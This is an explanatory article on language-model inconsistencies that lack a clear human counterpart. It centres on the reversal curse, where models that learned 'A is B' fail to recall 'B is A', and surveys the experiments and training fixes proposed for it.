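# Language model inconsistencies with no human analogue

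## What counts as an inconsistency with no human analogue?

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to answer factual and exam questions and to make forecasts. An *inconsistency* is two or more answers from one model that cannot all be right, whatever the truth is. Some inconsistencies resemble the ways people contradict themselves, but others look odd enough that researchers have doubted whether people produce them at all.

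Reversed facts are the best-known case. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. (Strictly, a reply of "I don't know" contradicts nothing about Cruise. It clashes with the first answer, which showed that the model had the fact.)

Reordering a question's options can also change a model's answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) includes an easy science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, chose option A, "heat". When the options were rotated so that A was "electrical", then "solar", then "light", it still chose A every time. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", reversed many of the models' preferences.

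Much newer models still get negated questions wrong. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer ("Madrid") to the negated one in 52% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40%. People might take the "not" for a typing slip, but the study did not test any, so it doesn't show how often they would give the same answer.

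A model's probabilities can contradict each other even when none looks wrong on its own. Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance to a news source being careful, a 90% chance to its report being true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance if it is careless. The chance that the report is true must then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. If the model gives 65% when asked directly, its probabilities are inconsistent. These figures are invented, but Potash (2026) ran this test on seven current models in *Latent Coherence*. On the hardest group of questions, the average gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash was also about 13 percentage points.

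### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes *tokens*, units of text that are often a word or part of one. In training, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers call such a model *autoregressive*. To write an answer, software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The software can pick partly at random or always choose the most likely token.

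By design, a model's internal representation of each token in a prompt can draw only on earlier tokens, which matters for several of the failures. If the answer options come before the passage they refer to, the model has to represent them without any information from the passage. Whatever it writes afterwards can draw on both, but repeating the options after the passage still raised accuracy by 8.2% on average in *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026). A person who reads the options first can look back at them after reading the passage.

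Next-token training on a large body of text produces a *base model*. Developers then usually train it on instructions and preferred responses, which makes it an *instruction-tuned* model that behaves like an assistant. *Reasoning models* get further training, by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The final answer can draw on those steps because they are earlier tokens. This partly gets around the one-directional rule, since the model can restate the options after reading the passage.

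An experimenter can also choose the *readout*, which is either the answer the model writes or the probabilities it gives to the candidate tokens. This choice can change how bad a contradiction looks. In the radiator example, the written answers make the model look as if it had four different beliefs about radiators. The contradiction looks milder in the probabilities. Under the three rotated orders, "heat" kept 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and nearly all the rest went to whichever option stood at A. The model favoured both the right answer and the option at A, but it favoured A more strongly. For questions about chance, the two readouts are a written number, such as "0.7", and the probability of the token "yes", and next-token training does not force them to match.

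### Contradiction, error and noise

If a model gives inconsistent answers, at least one of them is wrong, but consistent answers can be wrong too. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models filled the blank in the same way for paraphrases such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". The models, which are now outdated, gave the same answer for 50% to 61% of paraphrase pairs. A baseline program that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact was 100% consistent but only 23% accurate. A consistency check can find contradictions without a list of correct answers, but passing it is little evidence that a model is accurate.

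Random variation is harder to set aside. If a model picks its tokens partly at random, it may give different answers to the very same prompt, and two such answers do contradict each other. But a contradiction that goes away when one averages over repeated runs differs from one that survives. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a fixed table of gene data and ran every prompt ten times. The runs were nearly identical. Then Riasat reworded a request for the top twenty genes, and the overlap between Gemini 3's two lists, counted as shared genes divided by all genes on either list, fell to 0.08. For GPT-5.2 it was 0.74. So a model can be almost free of sampling noise and still depend heavily on wording. The example isn't quite clean, because one wording stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, and a careful human analyst might also have treated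 them as different requests. (Claude Opus 4.5 scored a perfect 1.00 on this comparison. On three other selection tasks with the same table, none of its genes matched the reference list.)

Potash does the separation with a formula. For question $i$ in wording $k$, let $r_{ik}$ be the gap between the model's direct answer and the answer its other probabilities imply, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$). Potash treats this gap as

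$$r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik},$$

where $\mu_i$ is a contradiction that stays the same under every wording and $e_{ik}$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With three wordings per question, averaging still leaves $\sigma^2/3$ of noise, so the estimate of the persistent part subtracts it:

$$\langle\mu^2\rangle \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}.$$

The square root of this quantity is the *persistent residual*. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, and about the same noise. Their persistent residuals were 0.11 and 0.28, and only Gemini's was clearly above zero. On these figures, re-asking and averaging would remove most of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's, though the uncertainty ranges overlap enough that this contrast is only suggestive. Potash's "noise" also includes the effect of rewording. Rewording that changes an answer is itself an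 inconsistency by the definition above, so the persistent part understates the total.

In what follows, *coherence* means agreement with the rules of probability. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses "incoherence" differently. It splits a model's error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which doesn't, and calls variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". A model that contradicted itself in the same way on every run would score zero on that measure.

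### Where a contradiction can come from

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that one should predict a model's quirks from the training task, training text and architecture that shaped it. They compare this to human back pain, which biologists trace partly to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. For inconsistencies, the scheme needs one more distinction, because text can mislead a model in two different ways.

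Training text can record habits of human thought. People respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate than to the same treatment described as having a 10% mortality rate. Their writing reflects this, and a model trained to continue that writing may pick up the habit. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, examined 32 such biases and traced them mainly to pretraining, the long first phase of training, rather than to later fine-tuning. This fits the explanation that models learn the biases from human text but does not prove it, because models that share pretraining share an architecture as well as a body of text.

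Language models also learn statistical patterns in text that don't match any human habit of thought. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 could count the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, probably because "30" appears more often in writing. A model with this bias would tend to answer "30" for a list of 29 letters and "30" again after someone added a letter. No human reasoning lies behind this contradiction, since people don't miscount because one number is more common in writing than another. These results are old. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was less sensitive to how common a text was, though the effect remained.

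Other inconsistencies come from how the model works and is trained, including the one-directional rule and whatever the training procedure rewards. Lin's review describes models that agree both with "I am an extrovert" and with "I am an introvert", and links this tendency to training that rewards the responses human raters prefer, which teaches models to agree if raters like agreement.

These causes overlap. The popularity of "30" in text leads to a counting error only through next-token training, so both the text and the training method contribute. Phi-3-mini's tendency to choose A could come from how often A appears in exam keys or from how the model treats the first option. Rotating the options cannot separate these explanations, because the contents move while the letters stay in place.

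### What "no human analogue" can mean

Researchers believed that people differ from language models in this respect before there was evidence for it. Elazar and colleagues called contradictory predictions "a type of error that humans rarely make" in passing, without a citation. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) contains a similar remark, that the order of retrieved documents makes no difference to human readers. Order shouldn't make a difference, but whether it does is an empirical question. It may affect someone reading forty job applications in an afternoon, for example.

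"People don't do this" can mean three things, which differ in strength. The strongest claim is that people never show the failure, and one well-documented human case refutes it. A more modest claim is that people show it in a much weaker form, which can only be established by measuring both people and models. The weakest is that people fail in a similar way and to a similar degree, but for a different reason. Matching error rates can't refute this last claim, because it is about mechanism. Yoon and colleagues' account of how models handle negation is an example. In psychologists' accounts, people recall that Madrid is the capital of Spain and use this to rule it out. In Yoon and colleagues' account, the models suppress "Madrid" and promote some favourite alternative, and they still output "Madrid" when the suppression is too weak.

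Contradictory probabilities have a human analogue. People's probability judgments break the same rules, and Ku and colleagues show that GPT-4's judgments depart from those rules in a pattern that resembles people's. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) cautions against treating a strange failure as proof that a model has no real understanding, because psychologists have catalogued many strange and predictable failures in people. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, the small model Gemma 4 12B correlated with individual participants as strongly as the participants correlated with one another in 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format.

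Older results suggest that models fail differently from people, but they also show how hard a fair comparison is. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve classic puzzles from the psychology of reasoning and found that most wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. They also counted it as irrational that the models' answers changed between repetitions of the same puzzle. But they asked each model every puzzle ten times, while the human studies asked each person once. A person asked ten times would remember the earlier answers and probably stick to them. Most tests of models ask each question in a new conversation, where nothing carries over from earlier ones. The closer human comparison is often between separate groups of people who see different versions of a question, which is how framing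 effects were first found. A *human analogue* is therefore a similar failure in people, of comparable size and under comparable conditions.

Knowing the cause of a contradiction helps predict what would change it. If a model copied its incoherence from people, different training text should change it, and a larger model trained on the same text might copy it more faithfully. If the incoherence comes from the model's own limits, new text should have little effect, and changing the architecture, training method or computing power should have more. Artefacts of word frequency also respond to the training data, so distinguishing them from copied habits requires a comparison with people.

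Whether language models copied their incoherence from humans matters to a larger argument about advanced AI. Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by incoherence, meaning how poorly a single goal explains their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence also ranked higher for incoherence. If this reflects something general about minds, human incoherence is a reason to expect advanced AI to be incoherent too. Language models could be independent evidence for this idea only if they didn't copy their incoherence from humans. If they did, a system trained in some other way might not share it.

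## Why does a model that learned "A is B" fail to answer "B is A"?

GPT-4's trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could have several causes. Few web pages may mention her, or OpenAI may have trained the model to be discreet about private individuals. To test whether word order in training could cause such a failure by itself, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, taught models facts that nobody had written down before. The *reversal curse* is a model's failure to recall "B is A" after training only on "A is B".

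### The founding experiments

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up celebrities, each with a name and a description that fits nobody else. Daphne Barrington, for example, is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Thirty of the facts appeared only with the name first, thirty only with the description first, and thirty in both orders, in separate documents. The last thirty served as a hint that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings in each order used, which made 3,600 short documents in total. The researchers then *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-3 on these documents, which means they took the finished model and continued training it on this small new body of text. Afterwards they asked about each fact in ten wordings that were not in the training documents.

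The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave the exact answer this often:

| Order in training | Question in the same direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is low partly because it is harder to reproduce a long description exactly than a name.)

A model that gets every question wrong may still have learned something, because the correct name could have become more likely without becoming the most likely. Berglund and colleagues therefore prompted the models with descriptions from the name-first facts and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. In eleven of the runs, the random name was slightly more likely on average. As far as this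 test could detect, training on facts about Daphne Barrington had taught the models nothing about who directed *A Journey Through Time*. The result was the same with other training settings, with more data (40,000 documents), and with Llama-1, a family of models from Meta.

Another experiment trained Llama-1 models on instructions instead of facts about celebrities. The instructions were worded either "Answer [question] with [answer]" or "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", which describe the same behaviour. The models were then given the question. They answered correctly more than 80% of the time if the training instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% of the time if it had put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute the correct answers in the second case to chance.

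The test on real people is the best known of the three and the weakest. GPT-4 could name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. (A chart caption in the same paper gives 28%.) But nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, so the researchers could not check that its training text contained these facts in one direction only. They had also picked the pairs because GPT-4 got them right in one direction, so mistakes could show up only in the other. Naming the child is also harder, because most parents of film stars are obscure and some have several children. GPT-4's training to protect people's privacy may also have made it less likely to answer, but this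 can't fully explain the gap, because Llama-1 models without any such training also named parents much more often than children.

Models with the reversal curse fail to apply a regularity of human writing to new facts. People who write a fact in one order often write it in the other order too, sometimes in the same document. A good predictor of text trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director" would therefore raise its estimate of the probability of "The director is Daphne Barrington", but GPT-3 did not. This breaks no rule of probability, because the two sentences are different strings of tokens and a model can assign a high probability to one and not the other. But the failure is hard to explain as a habit copied from people, since people often write facts in both orders.

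### How next-token training stores a fact one way

Write A for the name and B for the description in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". Next-token training on this sentence makes B likelier after A by reducing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(B \mid A).$$

Training on "A is B" never requires the model to predict A from B. The name, A, comes first, so after reading B the model only has to predict a full stop. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that training on text where A always precedes B increases $p(B \mid A)$ but does not guarantee an increase in $p(A \mid B)$.

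A toy model makes this precise. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, build on a 2024 analysis of training dynamics by Zhu and colleagues. In the simplest version, A and B are single tokens and the language model is nothing more than a table $Y$. The entry $Y_{C,X}$ measures how strongly the token $X$ supports $C$ as the next token, and the probabilities after A are

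$$p(C \mid A) = \frac{e^{Y_{C,A}}}{\sum_D e^{Y_{D,A}}}.$$

The effect of one training step on "A B" follows from the slopes of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{B,A}} = -(1 - p(B \mid A)), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{C,A}} = p(C \mid A) \ \text{ for } C \neq B, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{C,B}} = 0 \ \text{ for every } C.$$

Training moves each entry in the direction that reduces the loss, so it raises the entry for "B after A", lowers the entries for every other token after A, and doesn't change the entries for tokens after B. If every entry starts at zero, $p(B \mid A)$ approaches 1, but $p(A \mid B)$ stays at one divided by the vocabulary size, however long training continues. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 0.002%.

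Real models use the same weights for many purposes rather than keeping a separate entry for every pair of tokens, so a training step on "A is B" could in principle also change what the model predicts after B. Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation for why it doesn't. The step may add information about B to the model's internal representation of A. It would make sense to add information about A to the representation of B as well, but the step depends only on the present error in predicting B, not on whether the model will later need to get from B back to A.

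*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adds a possible reason. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It starts processing the words it has already read at the bottom of the stack, and settles the details of the next word near the top. So the lower layers have to represent a name that comes first in a sentence, while the upper layers have to predict a name that comes last. Each layer has its own weights, and changing the weights in one layer does not directly change those in another.

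On this account, a model stores a fact much as a printed phone book stores a number. A reader can easily look up a number by name, but someone who has only the number must go through the entries one by one.

### Evidence for one-way storage

Berglund and colleagues added facts to pretrained models by fine-tuning, which might work differently from pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Every biography began with the person's name, followed by a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They also trained the models on reverse questions about half of the people, so that the models would learn the task, and then tested them on the other half.

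Accuracy was close to zero, even when a question supplied all six details and asked only for a first name. It stayed there when the models had read five differently worded biographies of each person with the sentences in random order, and also with 50 times as much data and models more than five times as large. It improved only when the training text put some of the details before the name, for instance by ending each biography with "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger". (As Allen-Zhu and Li note, the question is then no longer a reverse one.)

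Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Few people could do either, so this doesn't compare the model with human memory, but it shows that the model can recall a text much better forward than backward. With the Bible, GPT-4 could find the preceding verse by writing down the current verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. Each step is an ordinary forward lookup, which works because numbers appear both before and after the verses in the many copies online.

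Grosse and colleagues studied this question with influence functions, which estimate how much adding a given sentence to a model's training text would change the probability of a given answer. They used made-up facts such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Reworded sentences strongly influenced the answer as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence was much weaker, and removing the presidency from the sentence did not change it. The remaining influence came from the name alone, as if the model had only become more familiar with the words "Zorald Pfaff".

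Grosse and colleagues found that order also mattered in translation. For a model with 52 billion weights translating English into Mandarin, a training passage with English sentences followed by their Mandarin versions had an influence of 0.116. When the Mandarin came first, the influence was 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. This evidence is about ordinary pretraining, which Berglund and colleagues did not test, but it is indirect. Influence functions approximate the effect of small changes around the finished weights, and Grosse and colleagues accept that models might learn to generalise across word orders in ways the method misses.

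The most direct evidence that next-token prediction causes this failure comes from replacing it with another training objective. Lv and colleagues used GLM, a model that can train either on next-token prediction or on filling in blanks using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned two versions of it on facts about celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' dataset, each stated with the name first. After next-token training, both versions answered 0% of the reverse questions correctly. After training on the same facts by filling in blanks, they answered 88% and 74% correctly.

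Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of each sentence, which also produced correct reverse answers. They then changed the procedure so that it never hid the entity named first. The models were still trained to fill in everything else, but reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where this change was possible. So answering "B is A" depends on whether the model ever had to predict A from B during training.

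Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at how the successful models stored facts. The internal states for "A is B" and "B is A" were far apart, whereas they should be close together if a model had a single record that it could read in either direction. In one type of model, a simple statistical classifier could not distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between two unrelated facts, though it could have missed a more complicated link. Even a model that answers in both directions seems to have two one-way entries, like one phone book sorted by name and another sorted by number.

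### Reversing a fact that stands in the prompt

The facts discussed so far have to be recalled from a model's weights, but GPT-3 reversed facts almost perfectly when they were stated in the prompt, as *in-context information*. Berglund and colleagues showed it three worked examples, then gave it each invented fact in one order and asked for it in the other. Three of the four model sizes scored 100% in both directions, and the smallest scored 100% in one and 97% in the other. The one-directional rule doesn't prevent this, since both A and B come before the answer.

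Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same information in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on the invented celebrities, and separately put the entire dataset into its prompt. For each description, they then compared the probabilities the model gave to four names. With the dataset in the prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing would have given 25%. It did worse than guessing because it always preferred names that it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the description said.

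The contrast was weaker in two other datasets. When the facts were comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", having them in the prompt helped less. When the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model can reach the reversal through other facts. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" may get to "eagles are a type of bird" by way of "eagles have wings". This would help with much real-world knowledge, but not with isolated invented facts.

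Listing the candidate answers in the prompt can also be enough for models to do well. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six small chat models on the invented celebrities. After training on facts that gave the name first, the models scored between 0% and 4% when asked to name the person who fitted a description. When the same question came with four names to choose from, they scored between 65% and 78%.

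Lin and colleagues conclude that the models do grasp the link between a name and its description. But the models may only be using the names as one would use a phone book. With four names in the prompt, a model can look up each one and see which description matches, so it never has to get from the description to the name. The results for description-first facts support this reading. For these facts, the stored link runs from description to name, so looking up a name doesn't retrieve the description. The models chose at about chance level, even though they could answer the same questions without options. Mistral-7B, for instance, scored 94% on the open questions (measured by overlap with the correct wording) and 22% with four options. A bare association between names and descriptions that had occurred together would have helped with both name-first and description-first facts, so it can't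 explain the difference.

This is itself a strange contradiction, because a list that includes the right answer should make a question easier. Lin and colleagues attribute it to a tendency to start from names. When they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, the fact began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases, even if the model had only seen it stated the other way round.

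Together, these experiments show that language models can treat identity as symmetric. GPT-3 could reverse almost any fact in its prompt, but failed when it had to recall the fact from its weights. Very weak models may be an exception. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), GPT-2, a 2019 model, was given a sentence about a father and his son, and favoured a wrong name when the question reversed the relation. Unlike the smallest GPT-3, however, it was given no worked examples.

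### When is "B is A" a fair question?

"A is B" is shorthand for a fact that relates A to B, and reversing it can require changing the relation as well as swapping the nouns. "Mary is Tom's mother" implies "Tom is Mary's son", not "Tom is Mary's mother". According to Jeon and colleagues, if training presents a fact as $A\,R\,B$, where $R$ is the relation, then a fair test asks for A given B and the inverse relation $R^{-1}$. For "is the mother of", the inverse is "is a child of". Categories have no such neat inverse, because "Paris is a city" does not make Paris the answer to "Which place is a city?" A model that reversed every sentence it read would therefore make mistakes too, though of a different kind.

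The reverse question should also have only one right answer. Thousands of people share a birthday, so a model asked who was born on a given date may name the wrong person even if it stored every date correctly. This is why Allen-Zhu and Li's question with all six details is better evidence than their question about a birth date alone, and why Berglund and colleagues gave each celebrity a unique description.

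### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

The original experiment gives much the same result with newer models, at least small ones. Coda-Forno and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B, from 2025, with ordinary next-token training and found reverse accuracy near zero, although the model had seen many similar facts in both directions. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 4B, a newer model built for reasoning, on parents and children, people and their descriptions, and a set of general facts. It answered 81% to 100% of questions in the trained direction and 0% to 3% in reverse. But they limited each answer to 32 tokens, which leaves hardly any room to reason. The result shows that training a model to reason does not change how it stores facts, but leaves open what the model could recall if it had time to think.

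*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the strongest models. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A "direct" question asks for whatever comes later in the Wikipedia text (where did Oasis first play?), and a "reverse" question asks for what comes earlier (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). To separate failed recall from missing knowledge, the study focused on facts that a model could supply when it was given the original passage up to the missing words.

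OpenAI's GPT-5, answering without reasoning, recalled 82.9% of these facts from direct questions and 74% from reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from nine points to two. When the questions were multiple-choice with four options, nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

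Calderon and colleagues infer that models associate the two halves of a fact in both directions but have trouble recalling it from the unfamiliar side. The multiple-choice scores don't establish this, for the same reason as in Lin and colleagues' experiment. A model that sees "Oasis" among the options can recall where Oasis first played, which requires only a one-way link. Reasoning may help in a similar way, since a model can list bands from Manchester as its own options and then check each one in the forward direction.

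GPT-5's nine-point gap is tiny next to the drop for invented facts, where accuracy fell from 96.7% to almost zero, but the two figures measure different things. In Calderon and colleagues' study, the direction of a fact is the order of words in one Wikipedia article. Other pages may well state the same fact the other way round, and a model that has read both versions can answer both questions even if it stores each one in only one direction. GPT-5's small gap could therefore mean that it has overcome one-way storage or that it has read most of these facts in both directions.

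Telling these explanations apart requires testing a model on facts that appear in its training text in only one order. I found no such test of a frontier model, though one may exist. A developer could run one by adding invented facts, each written in only one order, to a new model's training text. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues suggested searching a training corpus for facts that already appear in only one order. That works for models with public training text, but the developers of GPT-5 and its rivals do not publish theirs.

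## Can the reversal failure be trained away?

Developers can try to get a model to answer reverse questions by changing its training text, the predictions it has to make from that text, or its design. Versions of all three have worked on invented facts, but the gains on real-world knowledge have been smaller. Most of the successful models seem to learn a fact twice, once in each direction.

### Changing the training text

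The obvious remedy is to write every fact in both orders, but nobody can do that by hand for trillions of words. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, automated it by training models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. Reversing every word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which does little to help a model produce the name in its normal order. They therefore also tried using software to find names and keep them intact, so that "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise". The model still predicts from left to right, but now it has to predict "Cruise" after reading his mother's name. Another version cuts the text into random chunks and reverses the order of the chunks, so it doesn't need to find names.

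Keeping names whole was essential for longer names. On facts about entities named with code words, ordinary training gave 0% reverse accuracy, even though the model saw half of the facts in both directions. Word reversal gave 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, while reversal with intact names gave 100% for both. When a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights had to name Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities from their descriptions, accuracy rose from 0% to 89.7% with intact names and 99.0% with random chunks. When it had to recall the descriptions from the names, random chunks gave 70.0% and intact names only 6.0%, probably because the intact-name method still scrambled the descriptions.

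The result on real knowledge was much weaker. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens of ordinary text, both forwards and backwards. Given a celebrity's parent, it correctly named the celebrity 3.6% of the time, against 0.9% for a model trained with the same computing power on two trillion tokens, forwards only. Both figures are low partly because the models were small. Also, only 5% of the reversed text had intact names, because finding names takes a lot of computation. The method did little damage on standard tests, where the best reverse-trained model averaged 48.8%, against 49.4% for the forward model.

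In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) left the facts in one direction and added sentences that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They proved that this is enough to overcome the reversal failure in a one-layer model. In Jeon and colleagues' table, each entry changes independently, so training on "Alice's husband is Bob" does not change the entry for "Alice after Bob". Ma and colleagues' table is the product of two matrices, so its entries are linked. Training pushes such a table towards a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values, which tends to be small when the table's rows are similar.

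A version with one couple shows the idea. Let the columns be the name read (Alice, Bob) and the rows the name predicted (Alice, Bob), and set every trained entry to 1:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|W\|_* = \sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2|1-x|}.$$

The lower-left entry is the fact about Alice's husband, the two diagonal entries come from the identity sentences, and $x$ is the reverse fact, which is not in the training data. The norm falls from 2.24 at $x = 0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, so the pressure towards a small norm fills in the missing fact. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal entries are 0 and the norm is $1 + |x|$, so $x$ stays at 0. The full proof covers two or more couples and assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites.

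Reversal was harder to train into a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on 100 couples, and adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not improve reversal. Adding sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with six copies of each forward fact, raised reverse accuracy from zero to about 50%. Accuracy was near 100% when the names were numbers that took up one token each, and 10% when names took up three. The models also learned a shortcut of copying whatever name followed "the wife of", which gives the wrong answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

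### Changing what the model has to predict

A *masked* language model learns by filling in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared this with adding masking to an ordinary next-token model, where each training example contains the sentence twice, first with some tokens hidden and then in full. The model might read "[hidden] is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" and then have to write out the full sentence, starting with "Daphne Barrington". It still works from left to right, but it has to predict the name from the description.

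Ordinary next-token training gave reverse accuracy near zero on all the datasets. The table shows what the other methods achieved.

| Facts | Masked model | Next-token model with masking | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The gap between 86.4% and 45.0% is weak evidence about which method is better, because the models also differed in other ways. On the two English datasets, the masked model was BERT-Large, a small Google model from 2018, and the next-token model was Gemma 3 4B. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained both kinds of model from scratch only on the abstract symbols, where both did equally well. The training data for all the models, including the next-token models that failed, also contained many other facts in both directions.

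The last column is better evidence about the cause because only the choice of hidden words changed. The sentences were the same, so this choice should not matter if models simply copied the failure from human writing. Human text supplies the word order, but the training objective makes models able to recall a fact only in that order.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same dependence in the forward direction. They trained a masked model on sentences of the form "A > B", sometimes hiding A or the relation but never B. The model saw B in every training example and used it as a clue, but when asked to complete "A >", it produced B 0% of the time.

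*Masked diffusion models* generate text by starting from a passage of hidden tokens and filling it in over several steps. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA and Dream, on facts about parents and children stated in only one direction. The models answered 44% to 54% of the reverse questions correctly, while three autoregressive models answered between 0.5% and 16%.

It is tempting to credit the masking alone, but Jeon and colleagues point out a gap in that explanation. Hiding the first name in "Alice's child is Bob" teaches the model to fill a blank to the left of "Bob". The reverse question, "Bob's parent is ...", has its blank on the right. Their one-layer analysis explains why the lesson carries over. The support that a token B at position $j$ gives to the answer A in a blank at position $i$ is

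$$\alpha_{ij}\, Y_{A,B},$$

where $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly B suggests A and $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much attention the blank pays to position $j$. Training on the left-hand blank raises $Y_{A,B}$, because

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y_{A,B}} \le -\alpha_{ij}\,(1 - p(A)) < 0.$$

Most current models use position only to compute $\alpha_{ij}$, so a blank on the right can also use the stronger $Y_{A,B}$ if it attends to B enough. Jeon and colleagues tested this by changing how a one-layer model encodes position. Reverse accuracy on ten-token sequences was 11.5% when position was mixed into the content of each token. It was 43.1% with rotary encoding, which most current models use, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention by distance. The proofs cover one layer and don't predict how accurate a large model will be.

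Diffusion models can still fail badly on reversed questions. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then on matching questions. It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time, "Who is B's child?" 46.7% of the time, and "Whose parent is B?" only 24.9% of the time. Accuracy was also just 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which also asks for the parent, so direction can't be the whole problem. The effect of direction was clearer with companies and their chief executives, where accuracy was 77.8% on a reworded forward question and below 1% on both reverse questions.

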